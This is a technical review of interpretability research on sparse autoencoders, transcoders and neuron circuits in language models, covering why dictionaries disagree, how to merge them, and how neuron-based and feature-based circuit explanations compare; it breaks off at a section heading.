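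They explain this with the example of a layer that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary represents the same information more sparsely.

The usual sparsity penalty favors combining "blue" and "square" into one direction. Suppose the two separate directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and a blue square has strength 1 in each. The penalty is then $2\lambda$ in the six-feature dictionary. The combined direction must also have length 1, so its strength is $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly.

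In this example, anyone who knows the combinations can translate between the dictionaries. The "blue" feature corresponds to the shared part of the three blue combinations. But removing "blue" from a blue square leaves a square without a colour, while removing "blue square" removes the shape too. To remove only the colour using the nine-feature dictionary, a researcher has to subtract part of a feature.

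Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training an SAE on another SAE's decoder directions instead of on the network's activations. This meta-SAE, as they call it, had 2,304 features. It rewrote each of the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries as a sum of these features, using about four on average. For example, it broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

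As a check, GPT-4o-mini had to pick the original feature from five options using descriptions of the parts. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled those in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 features, and replacing them with the closest directions from that dictionary made the meta-SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse. So the features of a small dictionary can serve as parts for many features of a large one. The translation is incomplete, though, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the larger dictionary's directions.

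### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Dictionaries of the same size can also disagree. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed for the starting weights.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they first had to match the features of two SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine when each feature is active. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

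Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained from different seeds on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained the same way on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The proportion of unmatched features fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in each one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

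Some of these unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. When a language model used this description to predict where the feature was active, it scored 0.865, against a dictionary average of 0.72. A single training run can therefore miss features that researchers would want to know about.

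Other SAEs agree much more. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a counterpart in another dictionary of the same size, although they compared only decoder directions. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) trained a dictionary of just 15 features on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaging the activations over each sentence to get features for kinds of reasoning step. An average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched across five seeds.

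This is consistent with the 30% figure. Fifteen features in a layer with thousands of dimensions can describe only the broadest differences between sentences, and there are few alternative sets of features that training could learn to describe those. Paulo and Belrose had also found more agreement in smaller dictionaries. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell when more features could be active at once.

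Comparing two seeds shows whether a feature recurred once, but not how likely it is to recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They took one SAE as a reference and estimated each feature's reappearance probability as

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a feature whose cosine similarity to feature } i \text{ is at least } 0.7}{95}$$

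The average probability that a feature from one run would appear again in another was about 0.75, but most features were near one end of the scale. About 52% were stable, with a probability of at least 0.95, and about 10% were unstable, with a probability of at most 0.05.

The type of SAE made a large difference. The 96 SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active features on each token and need no sparsity penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues compared them with three other types on the same layer:

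| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained for several values of $k$ at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most reproducible dictionary was also the least accurate. This helps explain the high agreement Leask and colleagues found, since their GPT-2 SAEs used a sparsity penalty. Training TopK SAEs on 10 billion tokens instead of 1 billion did not remove their instability, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

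As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable across seeds, yet automatically written descriptions could still score highly. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects what the network has learned, and it also helps to check whether the feature reappears across seeds.

### What the unstable features contribute

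An explanation that leaves out unstable features may lose little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Unstable features are active less often, so the team removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more.

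Unstable features also respond to different things than stable ones, mostly fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

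Individual unstable features rarely reappear in other runs, but as a group they occupy much the same part of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable features covered another SAE's unstable features almost as well as that second SAE's own subspace did. So one SAE may use directions $a$ and $b$ while another uses two different mixtures of $a$ and $b$ that span the same plane.

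A synthetic test showed that dictionaries can disagree even when the underlying structure is the same. The test used 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty were unrestricted, and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was a sum of eight of these directions. TopK SAEs recovered the unrestricted directions almost perfectly with every seed, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane was much easier to recover than the directions within it.

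The result is less clear in GPT-2, where the unstable features effectively used about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A shared subspace that large leaves much about the features unspecified. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that the synthetic test shows one way instability can arise and does not prove that every unstable feature arises that way.

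### Matched features can have different effects

Most of these comparisons match directions, but a merged explanation also has to make correct predictions when someone removes a feature. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature using one SAE, then removed its match using an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the changes in the network's output. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the error is

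$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

with both sums taken over a set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A match that pushed the output in exactly the right direction but only half as far would just pass.

Li tested three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, with 2,560 matched pairs in each. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the combination. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among the trained features. In another check, Li kept every decoder direction but reassigned the encoder directions, so each feature became active on different parts of the images. Every pair failed, even though the decoder similarity was still 1.

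Li also compared what two features add to the layer itself, which is cheaper because it does not require running the rest of the network. The error at the layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the two features' strengths agree across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Applying the same limit of 0.25 to this error predicted the result of the full test incorrectly for at most 1.3% of pairs in any combination. Li devised this rule after seeing the main results, but it also worked well on a second sample of features.

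The formula shows how loose the usual matching threshold is. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. If two directions have a similarity of 0.7, the error is at least $1 - 0.49 = 0.51$, even if the features are active on the same tokens in the same proportions. An error of 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Two features can therefore count as shared in most of these studies without being interchangeable in an experiment. This arithmetic applies to any SAE, although Li's results come from image networks.

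### What the sparsity objective imposes

Some disagreements come from the training objective rather than from the network. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features must meet if no small change to the dictionary can lower the training loss. The analysis assumes the standard sparsity penalty and an ideal encoder.

The condition is easiest to follow with two features. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions, and let $m_2$ be the average strength of the second feature. While the first feature is off, the quantity

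$$\frac{z_2 - m_2}{m_2}$$

takes some range of values as the second feature's strength $z_2$ varies. The dictionary can be optimal only if $-\cos\theta$ lies within that range. The quantity is −1 when the second feature is off and rises as it becomes stronger. If the two features are independent and rarely active, the range covers everything from −1 to 1, so any angle is allowed.

Now suppose the first feature responds to dogs and the second to labradors. Whenever the dog feature is off, the labrador feature is off too, so the only possible value is −1. That requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which makes the two directions identical. A dictionary with separate features for a broad concept and a special case of it can therefore never be optimal under this objective, even if the network represents both.

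Training can avoid the problem by splitting the broad dog feature into separate ones for labradors, poodles and so on, or by keeping a dog feature that switches off for labradors. Researchers call the second outcome feature absorption. In a known case, a feature for words starting with "s" does not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead.

The penalty favors absorption. Suppose the network represents a labrador as the sum of a "dog" direction and a "labrador" direction at right angles to it, each with strength 1. If the dictionary uses a separate feature for each direction, the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the second feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can represent the labrador by itself, and the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$. The dictionary still has two features, but the dog feature no longer responds to labradors.

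Dorrell also shows that with this objective, features keep splitting as the dictionary grows. In the limit, every direction in which the data lie has its own feature, except that activations very close to the SAE's bias vector need no feature. Training larger dictionaries therefore need not lead to one final list of concepts.

The theory agreed with a real SAE. Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of features in a GPT-2 dictionary on the kind of text used for training, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. A dictionary is therefore partly fitted to its dataset, and a merged dictionary that works on one kind of text may not work on another.

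Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, expect dictionaries to become more alike as they get larger. They assume that the network builds its activations from a fixed set of features, with only a few active on any input. They prove that, under some conditions on the data, a dictionary too small to hold all the features will recover the most common ones. Larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones.

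They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds directions of high variance, the share was at most 15%.

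Peng and colleagues also found broad features that disappeared and then came back as dictionaries grew. A feature for words starting with "a", for example, became harder to find, then easier again at the largest sizes. But the largest dictionaries also allowed 128 active features per text instead of 32. When the smaller dictionaries were allowed 128 as well, the feature no longer became harder to find at intermediate sizes.

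This suggests that splitting depends on how strictly training limits activity, and not only on dictionary size. In the example of colours and shapes, an SAE that allows two active features can represent every input perfectly with six features, so learning the nine combinations would not reduce its error. An SAE that allows only one active feature needs all nine. Dorrell's objective instead penalises activity even when more features could be active, so learning the combinations always lowers the penalty. The two theories can both be right because they describe different objectives.

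### When training should give the same answer

Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can describe the same activation differently. Suppose a dictionary for a two-neuron layer contains the two neuron axes and the direction $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. The activation $(5, 3)$ is 5 times the first axis plus 3 times the second, but it is also 1 times the first axis plus 5 times $u$. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. A sparsity penalty on the sum of the strengths is lower for the second description, at 6 instead of 8, but a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ has no such penalty to distinguish them.

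Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some dictionaries always allow this kind of ambiguity. They also give conditions under which two SAEs should learn nearly the same dictionary and use it in nearly the same way, apart from the order and sign of the features. The main one is that

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

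where $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions and $z$ is a list of feature strengths. If $\delta$ is small, features that are active together have directions nearly at right angles, so they cannot easily stand in for one another. The condition has to hold only for combinations that come from pairs of real inputs, which makes it possible to check. The SAEs must also reconstruct the activations accurately, and the data must contain features in enough different combinations and strengths.

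Nelson and colleagues built SAEs to meet these conditions. In their simplest synthetic test, with 4,096 known directions, the best version was almost perfectly consistent. Matched directions had an average similarity of 0.999, and 99.7% of the features active in either SAE were active in both.

On Pythia-160M, the same design reconstructed activations well but was less consistent than an ordinary TopK SAE. The ordinary SAE had an average similarity of 0.81 and an overlap of only 40% between active features. A simpler change, allowing features to have negative strengths, raised these figures to 0.87 and 63%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training does not find the best solution even when the design allows it. The theory explains what would make a dictionary reproducible, but no one has yet trained a dictionary on a real language model that is as reproducible as those trained on synthetic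 data.

They also argue that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, both cannot be correct. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a reason why two dictionaries could disagree and both be valid. Some concepts need more than one dimension. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and a circle lies in a plane. Many pairs of directions span the same plane, and nothing about the circle makes one pair the right one. Two seeds can choose different pairs, and each gives an accurate description of the same circle. (SAEs can also use separate features for different stretches of a curve.)

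These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the two pairs of directions are only different coordinates for the same information. Interventions can test the stronger claim that later layers use one particular direction and not the other.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for groups of features rather than individual ones. They grouped features by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude each other. In a synthetic test, this recovered the original shapes even though individual features did not reveal them. Similarity between decoder directions was not always enough to find the groups, which is another reason not to match dictionaries by direction alone. But it is unclear how much of the disagreement between seeds such shapes explain. The unstable features in GPT-2 mostly concerned fragments of words, which are not obviously parts of a continuous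 shape.

### Ways to merge dictionaries

The simplest way to merge several dictionaries is to keep everything. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, average the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different seeds:

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \hat h^{(j)}$$

Averaging the reconstructions from $J$ dictionaries is provably the same as joining them into one long dictionary and dividing every feature's strength by $J$. This keeps every feature, including rare ones that only one seed found. But the merged dictionary contains many near-duplicates and uses roughly $J$ times as many features on each input.

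Averaging two SAEs' descriptions also weakens ablations. Suppose one SAE describes the activation $(4, 3)$ as $5u$, where $u = (0.8, 0.6)$, and another describes it as $4e_1 + 3e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two neurons' axes. The merged description is $2.5u + 2e_1 + 1.5e_2$. Removing the $u$ term leaves $(2, 1.5)$, although the first SAE alone would predict that nothing remains. Removing both axis terms also leaves $(2, 1.5)$, so the second SAE's prediction is wrong in the same way.

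Gadgil and colleagues' second method, boosting, reduces the duplication. They train the first SAE as usual, train each later SAE on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct, and sum the reconstructions. This keeps the first dictionary intact, but the later features depend on the first SAE's particular errors, so they may be hard to use without it. Boosting also cannot combine existing SAEs.

In three language models, ensembles of SAEs reconstructed activations better than a single larger SAE with the same total number of features and similar sparsity. The ensembles also produced more consistent features across repeated runs and did better at detecting concepts and removing misleading correlations from a classifier. These practical gains do not show that the combined features form one coherent account of the layer.

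Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs selectively, going through them in order and keeping each one only if its similarity to every feature already in the pool was below 0.7. They then built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance probabilities and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained essentially as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE, which explains about 89% on this layer. A dictionary built from the features with the lowest reappearance probabilities did worse than one that started from random weights and got the same short training.

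The pooled dictionary avoids most of the duplication of an ensemble and is much more reproducible than a single TopK SAE. On a standard set of benchmarks, its features were slightly easier to describe (an average score of 0.85 instead of 0.82) and slightly better at detecting concepts. It did slightly worse on two tests that remove features to produce a specific effect (0.26 instead of 0.27, and 0.09 instead of 0.11).

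Selecting for stability has drawbacks that these averages may not show. A feature that appears in only one run, like the one for Supreme Court citations, would probably not survive. Under the 0.7 threshold, some features also count as duplicates even though removing each would have a different effect. During the final training, some selected features shifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

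A researcher could instead discard the individual unstable features and keep only the subspace they share. This preserves what the dictionaries agree on without choosing one SAE's directions over another's. It makes sense for a concept such as the days of the week, where the plane matters more than the choice of axes. But it loses the separate feature descriptions and information about when each feature is active, and the unstable subspace in GPT-2 is too large to interpret as a single unit. Keeping stable features as individual directions and grouping the rest into small subspaces would lose less information, provided that researchers can find the groups and show that intervening on them has the same effect whichever dictionary they came from.

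## Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B traced through neurons and through learned features

Many researchers build circuits from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features because they expect circuits of neurons to be too large to read. Arora and colleagues tested this by tracing subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B through both neurons and SAE features, and got circuits of about the same size. Neuron circuits had looked larger in earlier comparisons because of where researchers measured the neurons and how they chose which ones to keep.

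### Four agreement tasks

In each task, the model must continue the start of a sentence with the correct verb form. In the simplest task, "The parents" should lead to "are" and "The parent" to "is". Two harder tasks separate the subject from its verb, one with a phrase such as "near the cars" and the other with a relative clause. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. In the remaining task, the model must supply the verb inside the relative clause, so "The athlete that the managers" should lead to "like" and "The athlete that the manager" to "likes".

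Arora and colleagues used 300 such pairs per task to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They scored every unit by its estimated effect on the logit difference between the two verb forms and kept the highest-scoring ones, counting a neuron that matters at two token positions as two units. They then replaced all the other units with their mean activity and measured the circuit's faithfulness and completeness.

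When the units are neurons, this procedure replaces activity only in the MLPs and leaves the attention heads running. The resulting circuit explains what the MLPs contribute, but not how the heads carry the subject's number to the verb.

### Where to measure a neuron

Earlier comparisons measured their "neurons" after the matrix $W_2$, where circuits are about 100 times larger than just before it. Each of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama 3.1 8B MLP can write to all 4,096 output coordinates. If one neuron responds to plural subjects, a circuit measured before $W_2$ needs only one unit to include it. Multiplying by $W_2$ spreads the same information over thousands of coordinates, each of which also carries a little of every other active neuron's output.

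The neurons are a privileged basis, which favours aligning useful distinctions with single neurons during training. The output coordinates are not privileged, because we could rotate them and adjust the weights that read them without changing the network's behaviour.

The scores fit this explanation. Neurons had more extreme scores than output coordinates, so a few neurons accounted for more of the total effect. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread through the network, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers. Two Gemma 2 models showed a similar hundredfold reduction.

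### How to score a neuron

Even when measured in the right place, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. This remaining gap came from the scoring method. If the method scores some important neurons too low, the circuit has to include many unimportant ones before it reaches them, and the neuron basis looks less sparse than it is.

The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's value in small steps from $v'$, its value on the paired sentence, to $v$, its value on the original. It averages the gradient of the logit difference $m$ over those steps:

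$$\text{score}(v) = (v - v') \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v' + \frac{i}{n}(v - v')}$$

This takes $n$ backward passes through the network (10 in these experiments) and can be noisy in deep models. The alternative, RelP, takes only one pass. It calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the network, where the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity are fixed at their values on the current input.

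The simplified copy is still not quite linear, because each Llama neuron multiplies two values computed from its input (a design called a gated MLP). RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. For example, suppose a unit $x$ rises from 0 to 1 and a later neuron computes $3x \times 2x = 6x^2$. The true effect is 6, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is 12, so halving it gives the correct value. Integrated gradients would also give 6 with infinitely many steps, but the formula above gives 6.6 with ten.

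With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, though the model has almost 460,000 at each token position. RelP helped SAEs trained on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help those trained on the residual stream. Neurons also did well when the scoring method used only the original sentences, without their paired versions.

RelP freezes the attention weights, so it gives a neuron no credit for changing which tokens the heads attend to. This affects only which neurons were chosen, because the tests ran on the original network. The set of connections between neurons is also much less compact than the set of neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

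The neurons in these circuits are partly interpretable on their own. In sentences that begin like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at the subject are mostly in middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons are in very late layers and relate to the form of the verb. Other neurons are harder to describe, such as one that activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

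The apparent difference between neurons and features was therefore partly a result of how they were measured. Researchers should check that they measured two bases at comparable places and chose units from both with equally good methods before treating the bases as competing. Even circuits of comparable size may not describe the same steps. The SAE circuits could also include the SAE's error terms as nodes, so part of their faithfulness may come from activity that no feature explains.

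### Translating between the two circuits

To find out whether the circuits agree, we need to express the units of one in terms of the other. This is easiest for an SAE trained on an MLP's output $m$, which we can write in two ways:

$$m = \sum_i a_i w_i = \sum_j f_j d_j + b + \epsilon$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its column of output weights. For the features, $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its decoder direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is the SAE's error.

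The encoder shows which neurons drive a feature. If $e_j$ is the feature's row of encoder weights, its input is

$$e_j \cdot m = \sum_i a_i \,(e_j \cdot w_i)$$

plus a constant, so neuron $i$ contributes exactly $a_i (e_j \cdot w_i)$. The decoder shows what the feature does in terms of neurons: we look for a small set of neurons whose output weights add up to $d_j$.

In a made-up example, an MLP has two outputs and two active neurons, with output weights $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and activities 4 and 2, so $m = (4, 2)$. A feature uses the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ for both its encoder and decoder, with no bias terms. Neuron 1 contributes $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$ to the feature and neuron 2 contributes $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, so the feature's strength is 4.4. The feature reconstructs $(3.52, 2.64)$, which leaves an error of $(0.48, -0.64)$.

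Switching off neuron 2 changes the true output by $(0, -2)$. The feature falls by 1.2, which accounts for only $(-0.96, -0.72)$ of that change. The remaining $(0.96, -1.28)$ is a change in the error term. A translation that ignores the error term would therefore predict the wrong effect, even though it correctly identifies the neurons that drive the feature.

Matching decoder weights can also pick out the wrong neurons. Suppose the MLP has a third neuron with output weights $(0.8, 0.6)$ that is inactive on this input. Its weights match the feature perfectly, but only the first two neurons contributed to the output. With 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates, there are generally many ways to build a feature's direction from neurons, so a good translation has to use neurons that are active when the feature is.

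A transcoder requires a different procedure because its features read the MLP's input, as the neurons do, and are not computed from the neurons' activations. We therefore have to compare features with neurons by what they read, what they write and when they are active.

### How many features are neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made this comparison for 13 transcoders trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. They count a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units because each corresponds to a different input direction.

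Two of the transcoders were for Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the agreement experiments. Two thirds of the way through the model, at a threshold of 0.6, 39% of the features in the smaller dictionary were neuron features, and they produced 65% of all feature activity. In a dictionary four times larger, 16% of the features were neuron features, and they produced 59% of the activity. The overlap between neurons and features depends on the layer and the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up 34% of active features in the smaller dictionary, averaged over the second half of the model.

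A neuron feature is usually more selective than its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were active about a third as often as the neurons they matched. This selectivity may be why features look easier to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to tell apart as features when they looked only at each unit's strongest activations, but harder over the full range of activity.

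The other features are harder to translate into neurons. Some combine a few neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 become active, but each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features that mix two to four neurons respond to "red" more selectively. Others have no clear counterpart among neurons. For 75.6% of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the best-matching transcoder feature in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B was most active on that pair, whereas almost no neurons passed this test.

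It is less certain whether the network itself uses these extra features. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in an MLP's input affect the output of the MLP and of its transcoder. The similarity between the two patterns of change was about 0.3 for the full transcoder, about 0.3 for its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining features. This is evidence that most of the transcoder's match to the MLP's local behaviour comes from neuron features, though the test covers only very small changes.

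Neuron features are also more likely to reappear when the random seed changes. Two 32,000-feature transcoders shared about 9,800 features, of which 7,600 were neuron features. But this result depends on the type of transcoder. In a JumpReLU version with 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared and only 13,000 were neuron features. Dictionaries therefore also reliably learn features that are not neuron features.

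The pattern also holds for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, the type for which the translation above works. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 4.4% of SAE features matched a neuron's output weights at a looser threshold of 0.5. These features made up 19% of activity, and 83% of them reappeared in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 1.2% of the other features.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found almost no resemblance in meaning between SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet and the neurons in all earlier layers whose activity matched them best, which seems to contradict the results above. But its SAE described the residual stream, which adds up the outputs of many layers, so there is less reason to expect one feature to match one neuron. Even with transcoders, the match is poor in early layers. In circuits from nine transcoders, neuron features made up 38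 to 77% of the features in the last third of the layers but at most 33% in the first third.

Which basis looks better also depends on the metric. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the MLP's output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

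### Why steering vectors do not translate directly

Researchers have also tried to translate steering vectors into features. A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Researchers often make one by averaging the difference between activations on prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that do not. Earlier attempts at translation ran the vector through an SAE's encoder, but the resulting features seemed irrelevant and the reconstructions often no longer steered the model.

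Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found two reasons. They studied a steering vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. Its strongest feature had an activation of 95, and the same feature was strongest, at 89, when they gave the encoder a vector of zeros. The first reason is that the encoder's constants cancel a component present in all normal activations, but the steering vector lacks that component because it is made by subtracting one activation from another. The second is that the steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the constants dominate. Making the vector longer does not restore the component that the subtraction removed.

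The other reason is that an SAE can't give a feature a negative strength, while a difference can be negative. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour, so the steering vector should reduce them, but the SAE gives them a strength of zero. The SAE can also add a misleading feature that points the opposite way. One such feature was rarely active on any of the prompts, but it appeared in the translation because its direction had a similarity of −0.82 to that of a feature the vector reduced.

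*Line of Sight* (2025) skips the encoder and searches for a small combination of decoder directions that approximates the vector. This avoids the problem with the constants, but several combinations may fit equally well when features point in nearly opposite directions. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a new SAE on steering vectors, which gives a separate dictionary instead of a translation into the existing one. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of prompts separately and then subtracting, which allows negative values and gives the SAE only normal activations.

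The same problem should arise for probes, which are directions that a classifier uses to detect a concept, and for a single neuron's output weights, because neither is a normal activation. Multiplying $e_j$ by $w_i$, as in the translation above, avoids the problem because it doesn't use the encoder's constants.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A second behaviour lets us compare whole explanations. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, and found that the model first represents Texas and then uses it to get Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

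Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. On the Dallas question they found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, led the model to name other states' capitals. On most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

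The six groups match those from Claude, but the researchers already knew which groups to look for and left out most of the neurons. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by automatically grouping neurons according to which input words affected them and which answers they promoted. A language model then described each group. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability Llama gave to "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group associated with capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%.

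These results suggest that two different networks use a similar intermediate step, but they cannot show that features and neurons give compatible explanations of either network. The interventions also differed. Replacing Texas with California and getting Sacramento tests the link from state to capital more specifically than suppressing Texas does. *MicroLens* (2026) reports such a swap in a third network, Gemma 3 4B. Replacing the state at the city's token could make the model give the new state's capital, as long as the swap came before the final token copied the state, at about layer 25 of 34.

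In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) applied both decompositions to Gemma 2 2B. They used 100 questions, half about US states and half about countries, and had a language model sort the important units into named groups. With transcoder features, the language model found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activity raised it.

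The neurons were harder to interpret than the transcoder features. The language model placed only 22% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60% of the features. To end up with around 30 grouped units under both methods, Patel and colleagues started with about 150 neurons per question and about 45 features. The neuron explanations still lacked some intermediate steps. When the question was about the capital of the state containing Burlington, only the transcoder explanation had a group for Vermont.

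The two explanations may be compatible. Each unit's description is based on the text that activates it most strongly, so several neurons could represent Vermont together even if none of their descriptions mentions it. The transcoder's Vermont features can be used to test this. If $d$ is the decoder direction of one of these features, the active neurons with the largest values of $a_i (d \cdot w_i)$ write most strongly in that direction. If suppressing those neurons together changes the answer in the same way as suppressing the Vermont features, the two explanations agree on that step, and the neuron descriptions failed to capture what the neurons represent together.

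## Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku: separate features and one curved surface

Emails, scanned articles and source code often keep every line under a fixed width. To continue such a text, a language model must start a new line whenever the next word would not fit. It has to infer the width from earlier lines, without being told how many characters each token contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The paper describes the mechanism once with learned features and once with curves in activation space, and shows how the two descriptions correspond.

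The team removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 more characters, including its space and full stop, so Haiku starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which Haiku writes on the same line because it fits.

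### Families of features

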